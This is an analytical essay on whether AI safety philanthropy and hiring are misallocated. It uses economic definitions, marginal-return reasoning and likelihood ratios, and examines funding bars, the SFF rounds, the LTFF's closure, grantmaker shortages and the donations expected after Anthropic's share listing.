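# Empirical indicators of misallocation in AI safety funding and hiring

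## What would misallocation mean, and who hands out the money and the jobs?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. A small number of philanthropic funders pay for much of the work done outside AI companies and governments, and many researchers enter the field through fellowships, which are paid, mentored programmes that last weeks or months. Some people in and around the field argue that funders support the wrong projects and that employers reject people they should hire. Economists call this kind of problem misallocation, a term they use in a fairly narrow sense.

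### The definition

Klenow (2023), in *Misallocation*, defined the term for a lecture course on firms and economic development. Misallocation exists if a planner could use budget-neutral taxes and subsidies to shift inputs between activities and make someone better off and nobody worse off. The planner can only target what she can observe, and she cannot remove physical constraints, so the cost of transporting goods is not misallocation. The definition applies to people as well as capital. Klenow gives the example of black women in the United States, of whom 1.3% worked in high-skilled occupations such as law, medicine and engineering in 1960 and 15.8% in 2018. He suggests that better use of talent across all the groups that employers had shut out may account for 40% of growth in American GDP per person.

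Philanthropy needs a looser test, because almost any shift of grants leaves some grantee with less money. Under a rule that nobody may lose, nearly every allocation would pass. For a field funded by donations, misallocation is better understood as a distribution of money or people for which some feasible redistribution would do more good by a stated standard, such as the expected reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe. The word "feasible" keeps Klenow's restriction. If no grantmaker could have known at the time that an obscure applicant would go on to do great work, rejecting that applicant was bad luck rather than misallocation.

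A field can be too small without being misallocated. In *The Causes and Costs of Misallocation*, Restuccia and Rogerson (2017) use the word only for how a given amount of capital and labour is spread across producers, not for what determines the total. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, writes in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that funding still falls well short of the opportunities in the organisation's focus areas. That may be true, but the shortfall would remain even if every existing dollar were in its best place. Someone considering all of philanthropy could still call a shortage in AI safety a misallocation between causes, so a critic has to specify which resources are being considered. Here, they are the money and people already in AI safety.

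One bad grant is not a misallocation either. Funders in this field often back long shots, expecting a few large successes to make up for many failures. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes Timaeus, a research organisation that started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four donors and later merged into Resolution, which received $160m from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving gives a similar account of MATS, now a large research fellowship. The first grant, of $250,000 in 2019, went to what was then a side project of some students, and the first cohort had five fellows. A funder who makes such bets well will still have many failures. By the same reasoning, a few successes cannot prove the value of a funder's programme, although Manifund claims they can in what is a fundraising post. A careless funder who made enough grants would also have a few successes.

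Disagreement about priorities is harder to distinguish from misallocation, because people often describe both in the same words. Jaan Tallinn, who funds a large part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) grants, wants among other things to restrict AI through speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Each has a view, meaning a set of values and beliefs about AI risk that ranks projects, and a person who holds one view will find much of the other's spending wasteful. That judgment follows from the person's view, and it becomes a claim of misallocation only once the person states the standard they are using and shows that a feasible change would do better by it.

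### The equal-margins rule

The usual way to look for a better distribution is to compare marginal values, meaning the good done by the last dollar or person added to each use. Suppose the last $1m does 10 units of good at funder A and 25 at funder B, and B's next $1m would do about as much as its last. Moving $1m from A to B would then produce a net gain of about 15 units with no new money.

Each further transfer gains less, because A gives up its weakest projects first and B has already paid for its best ones. If each transfer of $1m raises A's marginal value by 2 units and lowers B's by 3, the second transfer gains 22 − 12 = 10 units, the third gains 19 − 14 = 5, and a fourth would gain 16 − 16 = 0. The marginal values are therefore equal, at 16, after $3m of transfers, which together gain 30 units. A fifth transfer would lose 18 − 13 = 5 units.

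Let A(x) be the good that funder A does with x dollars and B(y) the good that funder B does with y dollars, where x + y equals a fixed total M. If returns diminish for both, the sum A(x) + B(y) is largest where the slopes are equal, A′(x) = B′(y), provided both funders receive something. Restuccia and Rogerson derive the same condition for firms, showing that the allocation that maximises output equates the marginal products of labour and capital across all operating producers.

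A gap between funders' marginal returns, meaning the good each would do with its next $1m, points to misallocation. Average returns don't show this. Funder A might do 40 units of good per $1m over its whole portfolio, far more than B, and moving $1m from A to B could still do more good. The total amount of money, M, doesn't show it either. At the best allocation, both funders have the same marginal return, which is high when M is small, because good projects everywhere lack money, and falls as M grows.

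Coefficient Giving has long applied this rule to its own grantmaking. Its letter describes an effort to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them, on the reasoning that money should move to another fund if it would do more good there. The letter also explains why its staff now want to think less in this way. Many of their best grants, which were far above the bar, went to organisations that did not exist until a grantmaker recruited a founder. In the two-funder example, the projects already exist and are ranked by merit. In practice, grantmakers partly create the list of projects, so comparing the last dollars of two existing lists misses the projects that nobody has started yet.

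The rule also assumes that the 10 and the 25 measure the same thing, but funders with different views may have no common unit. It assumes, too, that the money can move. Nobody can force a donor such as Tallinn to fund another funder's preferred project, so moving money between funders usually requires one donor to persuade another. Even a single funder can face internal obstacles. The outgoing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which backed individuals and small projects until it closed in August 2026, partly blamed institutional friction around grants to individuals, for-profits and policy-adjacent work. Finally, the rule assumes that somebody knows the values. A grantmaker who rates B's next project at 25 is estimating, and if the true value is 10, moving the money there gains nothing.

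Economists who measured margins ran into this last problem. In 2009, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Klenow estimated how far manufacturing productivity would rise if every plant in an industry had the same marginal returns. Restuccia and Rogerson report the estimated gains as 86 to 110% in China, 100 to 128% in India and 30 to 43% in the United States. They also give reasons to discount such figures: plants may use different methods of production, firms commit inputs before they know the outcome, adjusting them later is costly, and data contain errors. Klenow himself does not count measurement error, unavoidable adjustment costs or differences in risk as misallocation. He also cites a study of farms in Uganda and Tanzania in which shocks, measurement error and differences between plots explained two thirds of the apparent spread in returns. That study had records of inputs and harvests. Because AI safety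 has no comparable measure of output, an apparent gap between two funders' margins deserves at least as large a discount.

Restuccia and Rogerson treat the choice of which producers operate as a special case of misallocation, but one that is hard to measure because nobody observes the firms that never opened. The same problem arises in grantmaking with projects that no one funded, and in hiring with people who gave up and went elsewhere.

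### What makes a fact an indicator

Balance sheets don't show marginal returns, so critics rely on indirect signs. An indicator of misallocation is an observable fact that is more likely if resources are misallocated than if they are not. This definition applies what philosophers of science call the law of likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states that evidence e supports hypothesis H over a rival K if and only if P(e | H) is greater than P(e | K). The ratio of these two probabilities measures how strong the support is, and their absolute size doesn't affect it.

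The fact that some good project failed to get funding this year is very weak evidence of misallocation, because a limited budget will leave good projects unfunded even when grantmakers allocate it perfectly. For example, the probability of this happening might be 95% under misallocation and 90% under a sound allocation (both numbers are invented). The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so someone who began by thinking misallocation was 50% likely should move to 51.4%. This is true even if the project is excellent and its founder's complaint is entirely justified. An event five times as likely under misallocation as under a sound allocation would move the same person from 50% to 83%, even if such events were rare.

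Weak indicators can add up, but only if they are independent. Ten independent facts with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 each would together move an observer from 50% to about 63%. Ten complaints about the same funder in the same year are not independent, so they will usually move the observer less.

The probabilities are also hard to set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statisticians and philosophers known as likelihoodists accept such ratios only where each hypothesis gives the evidence an exact probability. "The field misallocates its resources" doesn't, because it covers everything from one bar that is slightly too low to wholesale waste, and those possibilities predict different things. Assigning 95% or 90% is therefore a judgement, and two careful people may make it differently. They can still ask how often each alleged sign would appear if funders and employers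 were doing their jobs well. Answering that question is most of the work of assessing an indicator, because innocent explanations make the sign more likely even when resources are well allocated.

### Who hands out the money

The fullest public list of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, itself a small funder, which last updated it on 1 November 2026. The table gives amounts in US dollars and staff in full-time equivalents working on AI safety.

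| Funder | Moved in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | ~$15M | $40M | 1 |
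| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | ~$10M | 2 |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly LTFF) | $1.2M | $4M | 1 |

Many of these numbers are estimates, some of them rough. Coefficient Giving's $1B is its allocation for all catastrophic risks, while its $409M for 2025 comes from the public grant lists of two funds, so the two figures measure different things. The $250M for the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience grants is extrapolated from the $130M or more that the foundation said in June it was finalising; it had published no list of these grants by 1 November. Longview's $200M was a target in hiring material that it has since taken down. The bulletin's $40M for the Tactical Opportunities Fund comes from private communications, whereas the 2026 figure in Manifund's *Trace*, a grants database that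 includes best guesses for funders that do not report, is $25M. Some money is also counted twice, as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and BlueDot makes its own grants.

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85B, more than three times the 2025 column, and Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the 2026 total. There are fewer independent funders than rows, because some donors give through more than one organization. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also provides $29.0M of SFF's main 2026 round, and Tallinn provides $34.1M. Both men contribute to Lightcone Commons.

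The funders choose grants in different ways. Coefficient Giving's staff find most grants through their own research, though it also runs open calls on particular topics. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors. SFF asked twelve part-time recommenders to judge applications in its main 2026 round. Around 40 other people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 from SFF for faster grants, which they can approve themselves. Lightcone Commons, which began in July 2026, uses a similar system with fifteen part-time evaluators. Manifund lets anyone post a proposal publicly and gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who decide alone.

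Manifund lists six of the thirteen funders as taking general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to distribute about $142M in 2026, roughly 8% of the total for all thirteen. Most of the rest goes to projects that a funder sought out or that fit a particular call. Grantmakers are also scarce, and according to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a new funding platform, billions in new money will arrive before the field has the capacity to spend it well.

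### From course to fellowship to job or grant

Newcomers usually start with a course. Many first study AI safety systematically in university reading groups or in courses run by BlueDot Impact, which began in 2022 as a training organisation. The next step is a fellowship, in which they work on a research project under an experienced mentor. MATS, one such fellowship, runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and Coefficient Giving notes that it admits only 4 to 7% of applicants. Fellows leave with a piece of research, a mentor who can vouch for them and some familiarity with possible employers. They then look for a job at an AI company, a government institute or a nonprofit.

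People can also seek a grant instead of a job. BlueDot offers Career Transition Grants of up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. By 1 November 2026 it had made 95 of them, totalling $5.65M, or about $59,000 each. It has also made 1,181 smaller Rapid Grants, totalling $3.5M, or about $3,000 each. Those who want to start an organisation can apply for BlueDot's Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000, or to Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, where funding starts at $200,000 and can exceed $200M. Some people, such as experienced engineers or civil servants, may skip these grants and go straight to an employer.

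Different people select grantees, fellows and employees, but the money often comes from the same source. Coefficient Giving made the first grant to what became MATS and gave BlueDot $25.6M over three years. In September 2026 it also transferred its career grants programme to BlueDot. A funder's budget decision can therefore determine how many fellowship places there are, and later how many jobs the fellows can apply for. This makes it hard to examine hiring separately from funding.

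### The candidate indicators

Six observable facts could, in principle, count as indicators of misallocation somewhere along this chain.

- Funders apply different funding bars, where a funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder still makes a grant.
- Funders hold unspent money while respected organisations report funding gaps, meaning sums that they could use well and do not have.
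- Projects that funders rejected turn out as good as projects that they funded, especially among marginal grants, which lie just above or just below the bar.
- Strong applicants and fellowship graduates remain without positions.
- Funding and hiring decisions contain a large amount of selection noise, the part that would change if someone judged the same case again.
- Several teams carry out much the same project at the same time.

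## Do funders apply different bars, and would that show waste?

A funder's bar depends on its budget and the proposals it receives. Suppose a funder has $10m and ranks five proposals by the good it expects from each $1m: a $4m proposal at 50 units, a $3m one at 30, a $3m one at 20, a $5m one at 12 and a $5m one at 8. The money runs out after the third, so the bar is 20. With $15m it would be 12. If the budget stays at $10m but a sixth proposal arrives, for $5m at 40 units per $1m, the money covers the proposals at 50 and 40 and a third of the one at 30, so the bar rises to 30. A high bar can therefore mean that a funder is short of money or that it has unusually good applicants. A funder with an endowment also decides how much to spend each year, so its bar depends on how much good it expects its money to do later.

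Outsiders rarely see a funder's bar directly. Funders publish the grants they make but seldom the proposals they reject, and a list of grants doesn't show which one only just qualified. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes closest to an exception. Each of its recommenders draws a curve for each applicant showing the value of every further dollar, and the funder draws similar curves for how far to trust each recommender. Software then divides the money. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports a simulation of how an extra $5m and an extra $15m would have been divided. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that had received $754,000, would have got another $780,000 out of the extra $5m. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had received $548,000 and would have got another $1.21m out of the extra $15m. Most of the listed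 organisations already had a grant, so the funding just below SFF's bar would mainly have gone to applicants it had already accepted. SFF doesn't publish the curves, so readers can't tell how much good it expected the extra money to do.

### The published ratios

Two sources with inside knowledge have quantified the gap between funding bars. Both figures concern Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, which Coefficient Giving advises.

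In December 2024, Benjamin Todd estimated, without giving a calculation, that groups Good Ventures would not fund faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists him among the round's recommenders, so he had just spent months comparing applicants. By his account, Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety and had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. He guessed that the groups it would not fund could draw on about 25% of the philanthropic money.

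By a rough calculation, Todd's range fits the view that the excluded groups should have received between a third and a half of the field's money. The calculation assumes that doubling a group's money always adds the same amount of good, so the value of its last dollar is inversely proportional to the money it already has. Let s be the share of all the money that the excluded groups would receive if every bar were equal. If they actually receive 25% and everyone else receives 75%, the ratio between the two bars is (s / 0.25) ÷ ((1 − s) / 0.75), or 3s / (1 − s). This ratio is 1.5 when s is a third, 3 when s is a half, and 1, meaning no gap, when s is a quarter. The 25% is itself a guess, and if outside donors spent part of it on groups that Good Ventures also supports, the ratio would be higher for any given s.

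The other estimate comes from Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025). Coefficient says it can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It gives four reasons but no calculation. The estimate compares projects Coefficient picks out for a donor with the weakest grants Good Ventures makes, so it doesn't compare two funders' bars. Another donor might also have funded some of those projects anyway.

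One of the four reasons is a matching effect. Many of Coefficient's best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single donor, so a dollar from another donor can release about a dollar from Good Ventures. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1 unit of good per dollar and such a grantee does v. An outside dollar then gives the grantee two dollars, which do 2v of good, and takes one dollar from the marginal grant, which would have done 1, so the net gain is 2v − 1. If v is 1, the match adds nothing. If v is 1.5, the outside dollar does 2 units of good, and if v is 3, it does 5, so full matching would turn Todd's range of 1.5 to 3 into Coefficient's 2 to 5. This is probably a coincidence, since the two were describing partly different organisations, but Coefficient's higher range doesn't necessarily mean it values the underfunded work more than Todd does.

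Coefficient also cites the whole field's lack of funding. By its estimate, AI safety gets about a twentieth of the philanthropic money that goes to climate change. That may be a good reason to give to the field, but a general shortage can't explain a gap between two uses of the money.

Both estimates come from documents written to attract donors. Todd listed organisations for readers to consider, and Coefficient asked anyone giving $250,000 a year or more to get in touch. The ranges may still be right, but a fundraiser who found a ratio of 1.1 would have had little reason to publish it. Nobody appears to have published a newer ratio by late 2026, and less precise remarks from that year differ. After his fourth round as an SFF recommender, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he would have been happy for his choices to get vastly more money than the round had.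 A few weeks later, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* said that billionaires had most of the obvious things covered.

### Where a gap can come from

An own-criteria test measures a funder against the standard it has stated. If funders do apply different bars, whether a funder fails this test depends on why the bars differ.

Good Ventures' restrictions look most like waste. Coefficient Giving says it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures decides not to pursue, such as conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy. If the standard is expected good per dollar, passing over such a group to make a weaker grant is a loss by Coefficient Giving's own ranking. But a foundation's owners may also care which organisations are associated with them, and by that wider standard the decision is not a loss.

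The size of the loss is uncertain too. Coefficient's AI policy staff have said publicly that they looked for right-of-centre groups for years, had millions of dollars available from other donors, and found few candidates above their bar. Critics answer that founders are unlikely to start groups that the largest funder won't support. If so, the restriction partly explains why the staff found so few candidates.

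Some gaps arise because a project gains more from one donor's dollar than from another's. A group that works on European policy benefits from having recognisably European funders, and a conservative group benefits from having conservative ones. When Good Ventures avoids funding a group for this reason, the decision isn't wasteful, because its money would do less good there.

The law imposes other limits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can't recommend money for an independent researcher who has no fiscal sponsor (a charity that receives the grant on the researcher's behalf). It normally funds for-profit companies only in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Foundations can't pay for political campaigns. A funding gap caused by these legal limits isn't misallocation, at least for the institution concerned, because it doesn't meet the definition's feasibility condition.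 Individual donors can sometimes fill the gap, which is why Astral Codex Ten directs small donors towards partisan groups and candidates.

Risk tolerance is harder to judge. A funder that makes hundreds of grants and wants to maximise expected good has little reason to avoid projects merely because they will probably fail, and if it does avoid them it falls short of its own standard. It has more reason to avoid reputational risk, because one scandal can damage other grantees. Suppose a $200,000 grant would do three times as much good per dollar as the funder's marginal grant, making it worth $600,000 of marginal grants. If it carries a 2% chance of a scandal that destroys $20m worth of other work, the expected loss is $400,000, which leaves $200,000 and puts the grant exactly at the bar. For a small funder with only $1m at stake, the expected loss is $20,000, and the same grant comes out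 at 2.9 times the bar. The two funders could therefore sensibly make different decisions about the same project. These numbers are invented, and in real cases no outsider can check the probability of a scandal.

SFF's 2026 round included a dispute of roughly this kind. According to Manifund, the chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, acknowledged that the company had not facilitated some applications that SFF's evaluators recommended. The company applied a separate test to these applications. It says it doesn't want to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

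Small grants also cost more to make, relative to their size. If assessing a proposal takes staff time worth c, a grant of size G is worth making only when its value per dollar is at least 1 + c/G times the normal bar. If c is $10,000, a $1m grant needs to beat the bar by 1% and a $20,000 grant by 50%. A large funder that turns down small applicants for this reason is following its own criteria, unless somebody else could assess them for much less and the funder never delegates the job.

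### Why a threefold gap can disappear

Funders may also disagree about how well a type of project works. Suppose funders A and B both consider technical research and public advocacy, and disagree only about advocacy. An advocacy project costs $1m and does 100 units of good if it succeeds. A thinks such projects succeed 10% of the time, and B thinks 30%.

| | Value per $1m by B's estimates | Value per $1m by A's estimates |
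|---|---|---|
| A's last grant, for technical research | 10 | 10 |
| B's last grant, for advocacy | 30 | 10 |

An observer who uses B's estimates would say that A has a bar of 10 and B a bar of 30. The observer would conclude that A is wasting money, because moving $1m from A's last grant to B's next one would gain nearly 20 units. By A's estimates, both bars are 10 and the move gains nothing. The two funders are equally efficient and disagree only about whether advocacy succeeds three times in ten or one time in ten.

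One of them may still be wrong. If A comes to think there is an even chance that B is right, A should value the advocacy project at 20, twice its own bar, and fund some advocacy. But the threefold ratio alone doesn't give A a reason to do that. Todd's estimate has the same problem, because it relies on his own view of the excluded groups' work, and some of Good Ventures' advisers would rate those groups lower.

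### The applicants whom large funders miss

Around the start of 2025 the LTFF made a related argument for its own existence. It said that most large funders make grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, accept applications only at certain times, keep to established research areas, or avoid anything that might look bad in public. This left people early in their careers, independent researchers and founders of unusual projects with few places to apply, however good they were. More than two thirds of the fellows in a typical MATS cohort applied to the LTFF. The LTFF also wanted to support researchers who could criticise AI companies without depending on them for a salary. It estimated that $1m a year paid for only about ten person-years of work, near the minimum needed to do all this.

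This structural argument is fairly persuasive because the gaps would exist even if every large funder judged proposals perfectly. But it doesn't show that the applicants in the gaps were better than those just below the bar elsewhere. The LTFF acknowledged that a full case would need cost-effectiveness estimates and direct comparisons with other uses of the money. A critic could agree that large funders miss small applicants but argue that most of these applicants belonged below the bar once overhead is counted.

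Events since then support the LTFF's account of the demand more than its doubts about replacements. The LTFF has closed, but BlueDot now makes far more small grants than the 100 to 200 a year that Manifund reports for the LTFF up to 2024. BlueDot takes an average of five days to decide on its smallest grants and twelve on career grants. SFF has raised the combined budget for its fast grants from $4m to about $20m. This shows that many people were waiting for small sums, and that assessing them was cheap enough for at least two organisations. We don't know whether the grants did much good, so the reply about overhead still stands. The newcomers also don't replace everything the LTFF offered. BlueDot is a weak substitute for an independent source of money, because at least a third of the $71m it has raised came from Coefficient Giving.

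### SFF's 2026 main round

All of this assumes that a funder's bar is steady enough to compare with another's, and the recent rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) cast doubt on that. Its main round has three tracks. Recommenders in the Freedom Track look especially for work against concentrations of authority, those in the Fairness Track for uses of AI that empower disadvantaged people, and those in the Main Track for anything within SFF's mission. Before the 2026 round, SFF announced budgets totaling $14m to $28m. The total came to $63.13m, according to figures Manifund takes from SFF's results page as revised by mid-October. The figures for the year before come from SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

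| Recommended by | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12m | $14.97m | $10–20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track | $2–4m | $13.99m | $2–4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track | $2–4m | $1.80m | $2–4m | $8.02m |
| Average of all recommenders | none | $3.58m | none | $10.40m |
| Total | $10–20m | $34.33m | $14–28m | $63.13m |

The Freedom Track's $31.22m is the most striking figure here, at roughly 8 to 16 times the estimate. A track is a panel of recommenders, and every panel may assess every eligible application, so the total doesn't mean that SFF found unexpectedly many projects about freedom. In 2025 the Freedom panel recommended $13.99m, while applications that targeted only freedom received $1.11m from all the panels combined. SFF itself said that the panels had crossed the boundaries so often that the tracks had lost some of their meaning.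 The 2026 figure most likely means that the funders deferred to three particular people far more than the announced budget implied.

SFF's estimates are also poor forecasts. It again announced $2m to $4m for the Freedom Track in 2026, the year after the panel recommended $13.99m. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* records estimates and totals from 2019 to 2024, and no main round in that period fell below its range. Including 2025 and 2026, every main round since the second half of 2022 has ended above its range. Because SFF normally exceeds its estimates, the 84% increase over the previous year is a better indicator of what changed than the overshoot.

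SFF published its 2026 estimates when Tallinn was the only funder. He gave about the same as the year before, and nearly all of the increase came from Moskovitz. If the applications had been no better than in 2025, the extra money would have lowered the bar, perhaps by a lot. But the applications changed too. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recalled that he struggled to find worthy projects in 2021, had an abundance in 2024 and saw even more good ones in 2025, and he reported much better opportunities again in 2026. Better applications would have raised the bar, and nobody has published figures showing whether this outweighed the effect of the larger budget.

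The valuations behind the bar are rough. Mowshowitz describes more than 200 applications and an official allowance of 30 hours per recommender, or about nine minutes per application. He spent more time than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. He also says that a single figure for the value of a dollar had to reflect many conflicting considerations.

An estimate such as Todd's therefore applies only to one panel and one budget. SFF changes its recommenders every round, and by 2026 some of the fortune behind Good Ventures was reaching applicants through SFF's recommenders, which may have narrowed the gap he described. Bars could change again for reasons unrelated to the projects. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is tied to AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are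 to lose 80% of their value within two years. If that happened, the same proposals would face far higher bars.

### Scoring the same proposals

Two funders could settle much of this by independently scoring the same set of proposals. The set should include proposals that each funder rejected and, most importantly, the last few grants that each one made. For every proposal, each funder would estimate how many dollars given to its own weakest recent grant would do as much good as one dollar given to that proposal.

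In the example of the two funders, A would score B's last advocacy grant at 1, which would show that the apparent gap was a disagreement about advocacy. If A instead scored that grant at 3, and B agreed that A's last grant was worth only a third as much, there would be a gap by both funders' estimates. A could then explain why it hadn't funded such projects. The reason might be a legal limit, a worry about reputation or that nobody had noticed the projects.

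Lightcone Commons already provides part of what a comparison of funders' bars would need. It lets participating funders see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money, and simulate how they and others would divide it. The scores would need careful handling because funders may not report their real interest. As Lightcone Commons points out, every donor would rather go last, so that others pay for the projects everyone likes, and a funder who expects others to support a project has a reason to understate its interest. Having funders score a sample of applications with no money at stake would avoid that. Another limitation is that Manifund's list of first-round funders includes Moskovitz but not Coefficient Giving, and both published ratios are about the money Coefficient advises on.

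## Why do respected organisations lack money while funders cannot spend theirs?

Comparing two funders' bars requires somebody to rate projects against each other. Identifying misallocation from unspent money alongside a funding gap seems to require no such rating. If $10m sits in an account while a respected organisation could use it well, funding almost any competent project would achieve more in the meantime than leaving the money unspent.

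A funder can spend its money later, so a grant today has to be compared with the grants it could make in future. A foundation that spreads its fortune over ten years will have unspent money alongside funding gaps for nine of them, however well it chooses its grants. Seeing both at once is therefore nearly as likely when money is allocated well as when it is allocated poorly. It is much stronger evidence of misallocation if a funder rates a project above its own bar, has the money, and still doesn't fund it.

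### From shortage to surplus

The field has gone from plenty of money to too little and back again within about four years. Before 2023, grantmakers mostly said they lacked good projects rather than money, according to *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), a forum post by an LTFF-funded researcher. Some of the money came from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the Future Fund left promised grants unpaid, and some organisations were afraid to spend grants they had already received in case they had to return them. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) raised its bar for grants. People drawn into the field by FTX's money still needed funding, and the remaining funders received a flood of applications.

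The post reported, as hearsay, that by July 2023 a new grant round, Lightspeed Grants, had far more promising applications than it could fund. An LTFF manager confirmed in the comments that the LTFF needed money. Open Philanthropy staff, by contrast, told one commenter that they had too few qualified grantmakers to hand out money fast enough. Another commenter counted 53 AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022, worth over $70m, and 135 from the LTFF, worth about $5m.

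The evidence for misallocation in 2023 is weaker than it first appears. A commenter suggested that the LTFF ask Open Philanthropy for money, but Open Philanthropy already supplied between 40% and two thirds of the LTFF's funds, by commenters' estimates. Open Philanthropy's higher bar also suggests that it was rationing money as well as staff time.

The LTFF kept giving $5m to $6m a year through 2024. For 2025 its public database shows only $1.2m, across 20 grants, according to Manifund. Some entries appear months late, but probably not enough to explain a fall of more than three quarters. The LTFF then closed in August 2026 with about $3.7m unspent, three times its recorded giving for 2025, and with applicants still waiting. By the end, more than a lack of money was limiting it. One of the outgoing managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that, besides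 the institutional friction already described, they had other work that felt more valuable. They set aside $2.8m for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9m for the successor fund.

By then budgets were growing fast again, and the older complaint had returned. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving staff wrote that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support.

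### The Anthropic listing

Much of the money that people expect next will come from Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. That pledge was worth $112bn at the offer price, according to an Associated Press report published by KSL. In March, when Anthropic was valued at $380bn, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8bn. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund.

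Donors can give very little of this yet. The co-founders can't sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, as Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains. After that, most must schedule each sale in advance, and many must wait 60 days. Many can't even give away most of their shares before spring 2027.

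The prospectus let insiders and some other shareholders sell up to 316m shares on the first day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth about $26bn. If the holders sold them all, gave a tenth of the proceeds to charity and directed a tenth of that to AI safety, the field would receive about $260m. Both fractions are invented, but $260m is much less than the $1.85bn that Manifund already expects for 2026. Anthropic had already let current and former staff sell up to $6bn of shares in February.

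It is unknown how much of the money will eventually reach AI safety. The US Treasury Secretary says at least one Anthropic co-founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children. Some safety organisations may also have to refuse donations from Anthropic's staff. Transformer reports that Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company, and a group such as METR might struggle to meet that condition if Anthropic's staff paid for much of its work.

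Shares that their owners can't sell or give away don't count as idle money, because nobody could redistribute them. The donations expected from them matter now mainly because they affect how fast other funders should spend.

### Are grantmakers the limit?

Julian Hazell was a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years before moving to the Astralis Foundation. His *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 under a wider definition. He had low confidence in the estimate, which took him 20 minutes. Dividing Manifund's $1.85bn by 30 to 60 people gives roughly $31m to $62m each.

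That figure is an average, so it doesn't show what one more grantmaker would add. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote that a new hire would probably move more than $30m in the first year and plausibly more than $100m. Without that hire, he said, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

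Muehlhauser was recruiting, so he had reason to describe the vacancy as important. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide, repeats his statement and adds that other major funders report the same limit. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so the guide adds only a little independent support. Hazell had also invited readers to apply for such jobs, but his testimony is more specific. He regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the bar rejected or left in a queue because nobody had time to evaluate them. A funder gains little when a former employee says this, and losing such proposals is a failure by the funder's own criteria.

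Muehlhauser said that Coefficient had extended the deadline for the hiring round because it had too few applications, but a rejected applicant later quoted an email from Coefficient that put the number at over 1,500. Both can be true if few applicants met the standard, which Muehlhauser said often happens in hiring rounds. He defended the high standard partly by arguing that managers' time is scarce too. By mid-October Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles, which might mean that it had hired enough people or that its managers could not take on more.

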